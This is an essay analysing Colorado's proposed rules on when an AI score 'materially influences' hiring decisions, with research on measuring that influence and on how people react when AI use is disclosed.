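This improves on New York City's law, under which an outsider has to find out how much weight a recruiter gave a score. An investigator could check all three of Colorado's conditions from the employer's records. The employer, which knows much more about how it made the decision, would then have to produce evidence that the output didn't matter. Seyfarth, a law firm, points out that under either standard, organisations may need to keep evidence that a human exercised independent judgment. An employer could still wrongly decide that it has rebutted the presumption and send no disclosure without being detected, but it would need something in its files to support its position.

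The standards differ more in how the employer can rebut the presumption. Under Standard 1, it could show that the decision-maker:

- recorded an independent judgment before the output was available
- didn't view the output
- decided against it
- relied on some other documented and consistently applied factor, such as a minimum grade
- judged independently in some other way

The first is the best evidence anyone has suggested so far. If a recruiter writes "reject, no relevant experience" at 10:00 and first sees the score at 10:05, the score can't have caused that judgment. An employer could have its software hide each score until the recruiter has entered a view. That is cheap to set up, but the recruiter has to read the file first, so it won't help an employer that bought the tool to avoid reading files, which seems right to me.

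The second item could exempt tools that screen applicants out. Suppose the ranking tool sends the recruiter 100 files and hides the other 900, including A's. The employer could argue that A's rank had no material influence because the recruiter never saw it, even though the rank is the only reason the recruiter never opened A's file. The department probably didn't intend this, since the presumption expressly covers outputs used for screening, and a regulator could respond that the rank's influence was far from trifling. A better draft would limit the item to outputs that neither reached the decision-maker nor affected what did.

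Under Standard 2, the relevant evidence would show that the decision-maker independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the output, that this information was consistent with the outcome, and that the decision-maker had the necessary authority and understanding. The draft joins these items with "and", so an employer arguably needs to show all of them. But it doesn't need to show that anyone formed a view before seeing the output, or that the decision would have been the same without it. An employer could satisfy every item even if a recruiter saw a score of 12 out of 100, then read the file, found a weakness and rejected the applicant.

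### The October draft

The department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft dated 6 October, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). The draft keeps the presumption, including the condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. It accepts three main kinds of rebuttal evidence: consistently applied hard cut-offs, an independent review of substantial information, and other contemporaneous evidence. The cut-offs seem to come from Standard 1. Requiring contemporaneous evidence should stop an employer from inventing its explanation after an applicant complains.

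Colorado replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence", and its regulators then proposed to define material influence by whether the output was a substantial factor. This doesn't quite restore the old law, because "substantial factor" no longer has its old definition. The table compares the 2024 test, as Mondaq's article describes it, with Standard 2.

| Role of the AI score | "Substantial factor" in the 2024 law | "Substantial factor" in Standard 2 |
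|---|---|---|
| The recruiter sees it and ignores it | Arguably yes, since it could have altered the decision | No |
| It counts for 15% and the interview for 85% | Yes | Doubtful |
| It is the only thing the recruiter considers | Yes | Yes |

The new wording therefore ended up stricter than the old, partly because the regulators made it so.

It is unclear whether the act permits Standard 2 to treat the wide range of factors between trivial and substantial as de minimis. Zweifel-Keegan's summary of the act excludes "incidental, trivial or clerical" uses, which sounds much more like Standard 1. Legislators had also just removed "substantial factor" from the statute. But the act lets the department clarify how "materially influence" applies, and the department says it based both standards on the act's wording, Colorado courts' and regulators' use of "de minimis", and public comments. I think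 Standard 1 fits the text better, but a court might well defer to a reasonable definition from the officials who enforce the law.

The act requires Attorney General Weiser's office to adopt rules before 1 January 2027, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups complained about the short time for compliance at the office's hearing on 26 October. The office doesn't seem to have published final rules by early December.

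The threshold may matter less at first. In a letter accompanying the interim draft, the department said Weiser would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjust. An employer's honest mistake about whether a score was substantial is unlikely to be either. The Chamber replied that such a promise isn't binding, and asked that the obligations not apply until at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

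### Does agreement show influence?

The Chamber still objects to the presumption, which Crenshaw says "conflates correlation with causation". A trained recruiter who reaches the same conclusion as the software for independent reasons would trigger it, so the law would presume influence more often when both the recruiter and the software are more accurate.

The first part of this is correct, and the problem is worse in hiring because most candidates are rejected. Suppose the software recommends rejecting 90 of the 100 people a recruiter interviews. The recruiter glances at the recommendations, ignores them and also rejects 90. If the two sets of choices are unrelated, about 81 of the recruiter's rejections will match the software's by chance. The presumption would apply to all 81, although the software influenced none of them. If the recruiter and the software are both any good at judging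 candidates, they will agree even more often.

But the Chamber is wrong to treat agreement as the trigger for the presumption. Agreement is one of three conditions, and requiring it narrows the presumption. If the department simply deleted that condition, the law would also presume influence when a recruiter rejected someone the software had recommended hiring, which is usually a sign that the software had little influence.

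The Chamber would go further and replace the presumption's test with one based on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. That wouldn't establish causation either, because a reviewer who could have decided independently may not have done so. A presumption at least makes the party with the evidence produce it. The Chamber also says the presumption removes the incentive for human review, but that is hard to reconcile with the draft, which lets employers rebut the presumption by showing that a human independently reviewed the case.

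Recruiters who judge independently would have to keep some proof of it. In the example, they might write a short note after each of the 100 interviews, which many interviewers do anyway. Keeping proof would take more work for a business making thousands of decisions a day, but that business is also more likely to be relying on its software.

Consumer groups had nearly the opposite worry. In July, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC (2026)), the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay urged the department to close loopholes in the act. In October they called the proposed rules a positive step but said deployers could use some provisions to evade responsibility. Kara Williams, a lawyer at EPIC, testified that many of the draft rules would "allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility".

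That could happen under Standard 2, for example. As under California's rules, an employer could have a trained recruiter skim every file, but the recruiter would also record that each one supported the rejection. Almost any rejected applicant's file contains something that supports rejecting them.

I find this worry more serious than the Chamber's. If the presumption catches a recruiter who was independent, the employer has to find its notes or send a notice it didn't owe. If the rebuttal is too easy, the applicant loses the explanation and the prompt to correct wrong data or ask for a human review. The Chamber can fairly answer that those rights also make an unnecessary notice expensive for the employer. But the employer can reduce its costs by keeping better records, while an applicant who never gets a notice can't do much.

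### The ranking of A and B

The ranking tool uses applicants' personal data to produce an output that guides an employment decision, so it is the kind of technology the act covers. Being passed over for an interview also counts as an adverse outcome. In one example from the draft rules, an employer uses software to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview and must send notices to the other 77, although it can meet part of this duty with notices it already sends under federal credit-reporting law.

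| Question | A, ranked 640th and never opened | B, ranked 60th, interviewed and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Did the tool produce a rank about this person? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the recruiter review it, or did it screen what the recruiter saw? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it consistent with the rejection? | Yes | Arguable |
| Could the employer rebut the presumption under Standard 1? | No | Only by showing that the recruiter judged B independently of the rank |
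| Could the employer rebut it under Standard 2? | No | Probably, by pointing to the interview |

The result for A is the same under both standards. The recruiter had recorded no earlier judgment of A and looked at no other evidence. The rule "open the top 100" applies to the software's own output, though the employer might call it a consistently applied cut-off. If the employer had rejected everyone without a required licence before running the tool, and A had no licence, that cut-off would be a good answer.

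SIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms, asked the department to go further and recognise that "automated out-sorting for human review" doesn't materially influence a decision. That would be reasonable for software that picks out difficult cases for a second look while people handle the rest as usual. But in the hiring example, sorting 100 files for human review meant that no human reviewed the other 900. An exemption that didn't account for those applicants could remove the notice from the people the software affected most.

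B's case is harder, partly because it's unclear whether a rank of 60th is consistent with a rejection. That rank was high enough to get B an interview, which suggests that the recruiter went against the software by rejecting B. But there were only ten posts, so a recruiter who hired the top ten would have rejected B too. The draft doesn't explain how to decide whether a rank agrees with a yes-or-no decision. An employer that wants certainty could write down in advance what its ranks mean, for instance that the top 100 are all worth interviewing and their order doesn't matter after that.

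If the presumption does apply, the two standards lead to different results. Under Standard 1, the employer would need evidence such as a mark from an interviewer who hadn't seen B's rank. Saying that the interview mattered more isn't enough, because the recruiter saw the rank before the interview. Under Standard 2, a recruiter who interviewed B, wrote notes that supported the rejection and had authority to hire could probably rebut the presumption with those notes.

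In this hiring round, the employer would owe up to 990 detailed notices under Standard 1 and about 900 under Standard 2. Standard 2 may be the better rule for the 90 interviewed candidates, since the tool's clearest effect on B was to get them an interview. The choice of standard would matter far more if the recruiter had skimmed all 1,000 files after seeing the scores. Standard 2 might then reduce the notices from 990 to almost none, while Standard 1 would still require evidence that the recruiter's judgment was independent.

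### Summaries and drafts

The summary of B's interview may fall outside the law. Both standards restate the act's exclusion for tools used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review. Such a tool isn't automated decision-making technology, so the question of how much it influenced the decision doesn't arise.

The exclusion means employers don't have to send notices about routine office work. The Chamber wanted the department to confirm that using a general-purpose tool doesn't trigger the act, even if the decision-maker refers to its output, as long as a human keeps full authority over the decision.

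The exclusion is a problem because a summary limits what its reader sees. If the notes of B's interview run to 1,200 words and the summary to 150, the model has left out or compressed nearly everything. This may not matter much when the recruiter who met B also makes the decision, but it matters more when a manager who wasn't at the interview decides from the summary alone. The right question is then the one in Standard 1, whether the manager saw the primary evidence or only the output, but because of the exclusion nobody would ask it.

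The word "solely" limits the exclusion, and so does the department's definition of an inference, which includes any "opinion, characterization, or non-objective conclusion" by the software. The model is summarising if it repeats the recruiter's description of B as unenthusiastic, but it is characterising B if the notes say only that B gave short answers and it turns this into "unenthusiastic". In the second case, the employer would struggle to claim that it used the tool solely to summarise, and the presumption could apply to the summary. The employer could probably rebut it under Standard 2 by pointing to the interview, but under Standard 1 it would want to show a judgment that the recruiter recorded before reading the summary.

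This distinction is sensible but hard for an employer to apply. The same model may summarise one candidate neutrally and characterise the next, so the employer can't tell when it buys the software whether every summary will be neutral. Someone would have to compare the summaries with the notes, at least for a sample of candidates. A simpler rule would exclude a summary only if the decision-maker had also attended the interview or read the notes. That would exempt most ordinary uses and still cover the manager who relied only on the 150-word summary.

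Employers should not be able to use the exclusion's other verbs to exempt a ranking tool because it organises applications, or a tool that sends 900 of them to a rejection queue because it routes them. The act specifically mentions ranking and classifying as ways of affecting an outcome. The Chamber also wants to exclude software that applies fixed rules set by humans. That makes sense for a rule such as "must hold a nursing licence", where the software only checks what a person has decided to require. It makes much less sense for "reject anyone the model scores below 60", which is just as fixed but leaves the assessment to the model.

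The exclusion also covers the rejection letters, which the model only drafted. The employer could even have the same model draft the notice telling A about the ranking, as long as the notice was accurate.

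## Whether AI influence on a decision can be measured

Nobody can directly observe an AI score's influence on a decision, so Colorado's regulators would presume influence based partly on agreement between the score and the decision. A numerical threshold would be easier to apply. Accountants start from five percent of income when judging materiality, and a legislator could try to copy them by requiring disclosure whenever an AI tool accounts for more than five percent of a decision.

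It is unclear what the five percent would be a percentage of. A tool's weight in a scoring formula is a poor guide to its influence, which is also a problem with New York City's weight test. The number of words or minutes the AI contributed shows who did the work, not how much the AI affected the decision. The most natural choice is the *flip rate*, the percentage of decisions that would have come out differently without the AI output.

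Even the flip rate depends on what counts as a decision. In the hiring example, a tool that replaced all ten hires would change only 20 of the 1,000 applicants' results, a flip rate of 2%. A 5% rule that counted job offers could never apply to this employer, even if the tool completely controlled the hiring. If the rule instead counted whose files the recruiter opened, the flip rate could be as high as 20%.

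### Two decisions, one of which never happens

If a recruiter sees a score of 35 beside an applicant's name and rejects the applicant, nobody can observe what the recruiter would have done without the score. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that researchers see only one of the possible outcomes for each person. The problem is worst when the human and the tool agree. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that when a judge follows a recommendation, the data don't show what the judge would have decided without it.

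An employer could run an experiment that shows the score for a randomly chosen half of the applicants and hides it for the rest. The two halves should be similar, so the difference in their approval rates estimates the tool's net effect. This difference can be smaller than the flip rate, because any rejections the tool turns into approvals cancel out approvals it turns into rejections.

Suppose recruiters approve 30% of applicants with the AI and 24% without it. The table shows the two most extreme explanations.

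| What would happen to the applicant | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Approved either way | 24% | 0% |
| Approved only with the AI | 6% | 30% |
| Approved only without the AI | 0% | 24% |
| Rejected either way | 70% | 46% |
| **Flip rate** | **6%** | **54%** |

Let p1 and p0 be the shares of cases approved with and without the AI, and let *a* be the share approved both with and without it. The flip rate is (p1 − *a*) + (p0 − *a*), or p1 + p0 − 2*a*. Since *a* can't exceed the smaller of p1 and p0, the flip rate is at least |p1 − p0|. And *a* can't be less than zero, or less than p1 + p0 − 1, because two groups that add up to more than 100% must overlap. The flip rate is therefore at most the smaller of p1 + p0 and 2 − p1 − p0.

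In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derived bounds of this kind for individual causes and effects. Their method puts the share of applicants approved only with the AI between 6% and 30%. The flip rate also counts applicants approved only without the AI, so it could be anywhere from 6% to 54%. *Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) explains that the bounds are sharp, meaning that the data fit every value between them. Repeating the experiment with a million applicants would make the 30% and the 24% more precise, but it wouldn't narrow the range for the flip rate.

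If it is safe to assume that the AI never turned an approval into a rejection, the flip rate is exactly 6%. Without that assumption, an experiment like this can show that a tool's flip rate is above a 5% threshold, but it can hardly ever show that the rate is below it. For example, if the approval rate were 24% both with and without the AI, the flip rate could be anywhere from zero to 48%.

### A judge in Wisconsin

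The best-known experiment of this kind took place in Dane County, Wisconsin, between 2017 and 2019. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls it the first field trial of how AI risk assessments affect judicial decisions. Kosuke Imai, a Harvard political scientist and statistician, and colleagues studied the Public Safety Assessment, a fixed formula much simpler than a language model. It uses a person's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the results into a bail recommendation. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), court staff gave the judge a printout if the case number ended in an even digit.

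*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 1,891 cases. The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of cases without a printout of the AI recommendation and in 25.6% with it. Because changes in opposite directions cancel out in these rates, the recommendation could have changed the decision in anywhere from 0.4% to 51% of cases.

The researchers could raise the lower figure because they knew what the formula recommended in every case, even when the judge didn't see it. The judge agreed with the formula in 69.9% of cases without the printout and 75.5% with it. Because there were only two possible decisions, every flip changed whether the judge agreed with the formula, so at least 5.6% of decisions flipped.

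The judge's overall use of cash bail hardly changed because the printout influenced decisions in both directions. Cash bail fell from 14.9% to 11.4% of cases where the formula recommended release without it, and rose from 43.3% to 51.6% where the formula recommended it. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in the accuracy of the decisions.

The 5.6% has a standard error of 2 points, so the true minimum could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. Even with 1,891 cases, it isn't certain that the flip rate was above 5%. A small employer would have too few cases to find out this way.

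The judge also handled cases both with and without the printout. After months of reading the printouts, a judge might learn what the formula looks for and apply it when there is no printout. The tool would then influence those cases too, and the experiment would underestimate its effect. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) is about designing trials for people who use a tool repeatedly.

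The net effect was much larger in a later trial in Utah, described in *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026). Across 9,855 cases, judges released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they didn't have the assessment and 23.6% when they did. The flip rate was between 5.3% and 41.9%. The assessment may have had more effect partly because Utah's judges decided from paper files, with no hearing and no arguments from lawyers, which is closer to how a recruiter screens applications. But the judges were also much harsher than the formula to begin with, so it had more room to change their decisions.

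### Writing down an answer first

A more direct method is to have people record a decision, show them the AI output, and then let them revise the decision. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, with 46 physicians and 736 answers to dermatology questions. Each physician answered alone, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and then gave a final answer.

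| First answer | Final answer | Number of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 498 |
| Wrong | Right | 110 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 105 |

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Those two figures alone are consistent with anywhere from 11.8% to 46.6% of answers switching between right and wrong. The recorded first answers show that 18.1% did, or 133 of 736. Some physicians in the last row may also have replaced one wrong answer with another, so up to 32.3% of answers could have changed.

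How the model presented its answer strongly affected whether physicians changed theirs. When a physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the model's sources seemed to support the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. A flip rate therefore applies only to the tool and display it was measured with. If a supplier adds citations to its software, an employer's old measurement may no longer hold.

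People also change their minds when they look at a question again. To separate this from the AI's influence, researchers would need a second group that reconsiders without AI output, which this experiment didn't have.

Measurement is also difficult because recording a first answer can change how people use the AI. *Who Goes First?* (2022) found that people reading medical images agreed less with an AI if they had recorded a provisional answer first, whether or not the AI was right. If recruiters normally see the score straight away, an audit that makes them answer first will probably underestimate the score's usual influence. In that study, recording the answers didn't lengthen the task, so an employer could reasonably make this its normal procedure. The audit would then measure the score's influence under the procedure the employer actually uses.

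*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 70 clinicians. They scored 75% on diagnostic cases without AI, compared with 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they answered before consulting it, and the difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance. But two groups can be equally accurate while relying on the AI to different degrees, so similar scores don't show that it influenced them equally.

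People may also influence the AI. In the same study, some clinicians answered before using the AI and then pasted in their answers. The AI was told to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's answer, but its answers still showed signs of being drawn towards it. If a recruiter types "reject" into the interview notes before a model summarises them, the model may produce a summary that supports rejection. The recruiter's agreement with the summary would then be evidence that the recruiter had influenced the AI.

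People also rely on AI less when they know that someone will see how much they use it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to categorise images with AI recommendations. They switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when an evaluator would see only their accuracy, but in 26.2% when the evaluator would also see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. The workers knew that the evaluator had instructions to care only about accuracy.

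A disclosure law could have a similar effect. If recruiters know they may have to use their records to prove their independence to a regulator, they have a reason to stick to their first answers even when the AI has found something they missed. The records would correctly show less AI influence, but some of the reduction would come from recruiters making worse decisions.

### How far someone moves

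For a yes-or-no decision, researchers often count how frequently people switch to the AI's answer. For numbers, they use the *weight of advice*, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains. It is the distance a person moved, divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If a recruiter gives candidate B 60 out of 100, then sees an AI score of 80 and changes the score to 70, the weight of advice is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean the recruiter ignored the AI score, and a weight of 1 would mean the recruiter adopted it completely.

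This percentage can be a poor guide to whether the result changed, even though it seems to be what a five percent rule needs. Suppose candidates need 65 to pass.

| First mark | AI score | Final mark | Weight of advice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 84 | 65 | 0.05 | Changes from fail to pass |
| 30 | 60 | 57 | 0.9 | Still a fail |
| 78 | 80 | 84 | 3 | Still a pass |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | Undefined | Still a pass |

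The first candidate passed because of the AI, even though the weight of advice was only five percent. The second failed anyway, although the recruiter moved nearly all the way to the AI's score. The last two rows show that when the recruiter's first score is close to the AI's, a small movement can produce a misleadingly large figure, and when the two are equal, the formula divides by zero. Yet an AI score that matches the recruiter's may still influence the decision, for example by convincing the recruiter not to check a reference.

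Researchers usually have to clean up such figures. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) discarded cases where the advice was less than five units from the first forecast, and limited the remaining results to the range from 0 to 1. The weight of advice was then 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert. Fitting a single weight to all the forecasts instead gave 0.55 for the same human expert. These choices are reasonable in a laboratory, but a company that could choose between them would have much the same freedom as managers who choose which figure to take five percent of.

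### When either can say no

The AI's and the human's shares of a decision often don't add up to 100%, though any rule about the AI's "share" assumes they do. For example, if candidates advance only when both the AI and the recruiter approve them, either one can veto a candidate.

| AI | Recruiter | Candidates | Result | Could the AI alone have changed it? | Could the recruiter alone have changed it? |
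|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | 20 | Advance | Yes | Yes |
| Rejects | Approves | 30 | Rejected | Yes | No |
| Approves | Rejects | 20 | Rejected | No | Yes |
| Rejects | Rejects | 30 | Rejected | No | No |

The 20 who advance needed both approvals, so the AI and the recruiter could each get 100% of the credit. For the 30 in the last row, either veto was enough, so each could get none of the responsibility. Their shares add up to 200% in the first case and zero in the second. A statistician could divide the responsibility equally, but that would be a convention and wouldn't reveal anything about what happened.

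If the employer removed the AI and let the recruiter decide alone, only the 30 candidates in the second row would have a different result, so the flip rate is 30%. But the AI rejected 60 people, and a law that covered only flips would leave half of them without a notice. That may be right if the purpose is to tell people whether the AI changed their result. It is harder to defend if the purpose is to let them correct errors, since a candidate the AI rejected because of a wrong employment date would probably want to know, even if the recruiter would have rejected them for another reason.

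### Recruiters, judges and social workers

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment in which 528 people had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for a job. The researchers analysed 1,526 of these choices. Two of the qualified candidates were white and two were not, so one group always made up a majority of the qualified people chosen. The researchers invented AI recommendations that favoured one group to varying degrees.

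For high-status jobs, participants had a 49% chance of favouring white candidates without AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. By the bounds above, recommending only white candidates reversed the majority in at least 41% of choices. Participants always did the round without AI first, so practice might have affected the later rounds, but it can't easily explain why opposite recommendations produced opposite results. Professional recruiters with more time and a real vacancy might resist the recommendations better. Still, these participants had the résumés and full authority to disagree, which is roughly what a legal test of human involvement requires.

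In *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with real job vacancies. In the first, a language model interviewed 1,108 candidates, and only some recruiters saw its report. A hiring manager then interviewed everyone the recruiters had shortlisted, without knowing which group each candidate came from. The manager passed 46% of the candidates chosen with the report and 29% of those chosen without it. A second experiment, with 34,493 applications, found a similar gap of 20 percentage points, though with a standard error of 11.8. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with micro1, the company whose system they tested.

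Recruiters with the report chose people with weaker résumé scores but stronger results in the AI interview, so the report evidently influenced them. However, the pass rates measure how good the shortlists were and can't be converted into a flip rate. The recruiters without the report also saw an automated résumé score, so the comparison is between more AI and less. This problem is likely to be common as AI spreads. A law that defined influence as the difference from a decision made without AI would have to specify whether that means without the tool in question or without any AI.

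Larger trials don't necessarily show how often AI changes decisions. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomised 1,559 Pakistani judges to groups with and without access to a language model built for their courts. Courts with a typical share of judges who had access and suitable training resolved 6.3% more cases, and appeals fell slightly. This is evidence about productivity, but it doesn't establish how often the model changed who won. Judges might have reached the same rulings faster, or different rulings that the losing side didn't appeal.

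An algorithm can also influence decisions without making them match its scores more closely. In a field experiment with child protection workers, *Better Together?* (2025) found that outcomes improved when workers had access to an algorithm, even though they didn't direct more investigations towards children with higher risk scores. They used other information to make better choices. A presumption that depends on whether the score matches the decision could miss this influence entirely.

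### Summaries

A summary can influence its reader even if, like the summary of B's interview, it contains no score or recommendation. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon. Participants rated each product on a five-point scale after reading its description, and again after reading an AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in random order. The researchers reversed the judgments in some summaries, for instance by changing a camera's "fast" autofocus to "slow".

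The summaries moved people's attitudes by an average of 0.64 points in the expected direction. The order mattered a lot, as these estimates from the researchers' model show.

| | Read before the reviews | Read after the reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative summary | 1.48 points | 0.62 points |
| Positive summary | 0.30 points | 0.16 points |

Negative summaries may have had a larger effect partly because people who already liked a product had little room to move up. Customer reviews, by contrast, influenced people about as much whether they came first or second.

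If hiring works in a similar way, giving a manager the interview notes as well as the summary wouldn't fully protect B, because a manager who reads the notes second may already have formed an opinion. Rating a camera for an imaginary friend is very different from rejecting an applicant, but *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) also found, in a larger trial with 2,004 people, that summaries moved readers' opinions and policy preferences towards the summary's position.

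A model can have this effect without inventing anything. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) tested 27 models on news articles and found that their summaries often framed a story more than summaries written by people did, through what they emphasised and omitted. An employer could measure the influence of its own summaries by assigning managers at random to see either the notes alone or the notes and the summary, then comparing how many candidates each group rejects. The result would have the same wide bounds as that of any other randomised trial.

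### Asking people how much AI mattered

People are poor judges of what influenced them, so asking the recruiter is unreliable, though it would be much cheaper. Participants in Wang and colleagues' experiment consistently rated the reviews as more helpful than the AI summaries, even when the summaries had influenced them more. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, participants who called the recommendations unimportant still changed their choices by an average of 49 percentage points when the AI strongly favoured candidates who went against racial stereotypes, though by only 4 points when it favoured those who fitted them.

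In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people rated a bad assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. Conversely, self-reports can suggest a difference that doesn't show up in behaviour. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people advised by an AI and people advised by a human differed in how much they said the advice had changed their minds, but both groups donated about as much as people who got no advice. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) therefore separately measured what people thought of an AI, whether they recognised its influence, and how their decisions changed.

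Some organisations have proposed standard scales for reporting AI involvement. Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) of the non-profit Real Good AI developed the Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) rating, in which creators rate their own work from 0 to 5. The researchers compare the scale to the levels carmakers use for automated driving.

| Level | What the AI did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
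| 1 | Spell-checking and similar automatic refinement |
| 2 | Brainstorming, organising or summarising, with a human producing the final work |
| 3 | Made some parts, without changing the core meaning |
| 4 | Contributed as much as a human co-author, or substantially changed the meaning |
| 5 | Generated the whole work, even if a human edited it afterwards |

The scale gives nearly the opposite of what a disclosure law needs when applied to the hiring example. The rejection letters would be Level 5, although they influenced nobody's decision. The summary of B's interview would probably be Level 2 if the recruiter wrote the final assessment, although the summary might be why B didn't get the job. The ranking doesn't fit any level well, because the scale describes how someone made a document, image or recording. And since a work with several parts takes the highest rating of any part, a hiring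 file that included a rejection letter would be Level 5 regardless of what else the AI had done.

The researchers designed the REAL rating for media and software, so its poor fit for decisions is not a design flaw. Readers of an article may well care how much of it a machine wrote. Level 4 also includes a kind of materiality test, because it depends on whether AI substantially changed the meaning. But the scale mostly measures how much of the work AI did, which is only loosely related to its influence. The ranking tool produced the number beside A's name in a fraction of a second, but that number may still have influenced the decision.

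### From many decisions to one person

An employer could measure its ranking tool's influence without much extra work. It could pick 90 of the 900 applicants below the cut-off at random, mix their files with the top 100, and hide the ranks from the recruiter. At five minutes each, the extra files would take seven and a half hours. If the recruiter wanted to interview nine of the 90, the employer could estimate that about 90 of the 900 would have got an interview if the recruiter had read every file. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 145.

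This is useful for a regulator to know, and a law could require it of large employers without anyone having to guess what a recruiter was thinking. The regulator would still have to choose what to compare the tool with, since an employer without it might not have read every file.

A couldn't tell from the estimate whether A was one of the 90. A's chance was probably lower than that of someone ranked 110th, but nine successes are too few to work out how much lower. Even a larger experiment can't show whether the AI changed a particular person's outcome. In the earlier example, recruiters approved 30% of applicants with the AI and 24% without it. The 70% rejected with the AI could include anywhere from none to all of the 24% who would have been approved without it, so the chance that the AI made the difference for any one rejected person was between zero and 34% (24 divided by 70). In Dane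 County, when the formula recommended cash bail and a judge who saw the recommendation required it, the chance that the printout made the difference was between 16% and 100%, even ignoring sampling error.

If a law required each applicant to prove that the AI had changed their own result, nearly everyone would therefore fail, including people whose results it did change. A threshold based on how the employer uses the tool, or on its measured effect across all applicants, avoids this problem. It would also entitle some unaffected applicants to a notice, because nobody can tell who they are.

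A could come closest to an individual answer by having a recruiter who doesn't know the rank read the file now. Colorado's right to human reconsideration could produce something like this if the employer hid the score. But a recruiter who knows that A asked for reconsideration would still know that A was rejected.

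## What people do when told that AI was involved

Even if an employer could measure exactly how much AI influenced a decision, applicants might not care about the figure. Securities law judges materiality by what the reader of a disclosure finds important, so anyone applying that standard to AI needs to know how people react when they learn that AI was involved. Much of the research finds that they think less of the person or organization that tells them.

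### The trust penalty

The best-known evidence comes from *The transparency dilemma* (2025), by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, business professors at the University of Arizona. In 13 experiments, participants consistently trusted people less if those people disclosed using AI. More than 5,000 people took part, according to Ober's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (2025). Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted a firm 18% less if its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if the designers disclosed it.

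The penalty persisted when people explained that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the output. Making disclosure mandatory rather than voluntary also made no difference. The penalty was smaller, but still present, among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about teaching, quotes two surprising results from Schilke and Reimann's paper. People condemn others for using AI "even when doing so themselves", and they trust an AI that does a task alone more than a person who does the same task with AI. The second result is hard to explain if people mainly worry that AI makes mistakes. Schilke and Reimann think people expect a professional to do the work personally and see AI use as a breach of that expectation.

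Schilke and Reimann's follow-up experiment, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), is closer to the hiring example. They asked 94 people to imagine working at a warehouse and showed them a letter dismissing a co-worker. Some participants, chosen at random, saw that the managing director had drafted the letter with ChatGPT. They trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less than the others did. This would be weak evidence alone because the sample was so small, but a second experiment with the same design had similar results.

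The letters to applicants A and B, too, only announced a decision a person had already made. If materiality depended only on whether readers react, the employer might have to disclose AI use that had no influence on who got the job.

### Written and visual content

In an experiment with 547 people, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins found a similar penalty for written messages, both when AI had written the entire text and when a person had written it with AI's help.

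But the penalty isn't universal. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which readers rated research abstracts clearest when a person had written them and a language model had edited them. Fully AI-written abstracts scored lowest on quality and trust. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about who or what had written it, and adding a disclosure made it more trustworthy. *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, cites research in which cloned voices increased people's trust in voice agents even after they learned that AI was involved.

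*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) tested AI disclosures on 40 news readers and found that detailed disclosures reduced trust but one-line disclosures did not. About two-thirds of the participants still preferred the detailed version, which also led people to check the article's sources more often. A regulator who judged disclosures by how much readers trusted the publisher afterwards would choose the one-line version, even though the detailed one seems to have made readers more careful.

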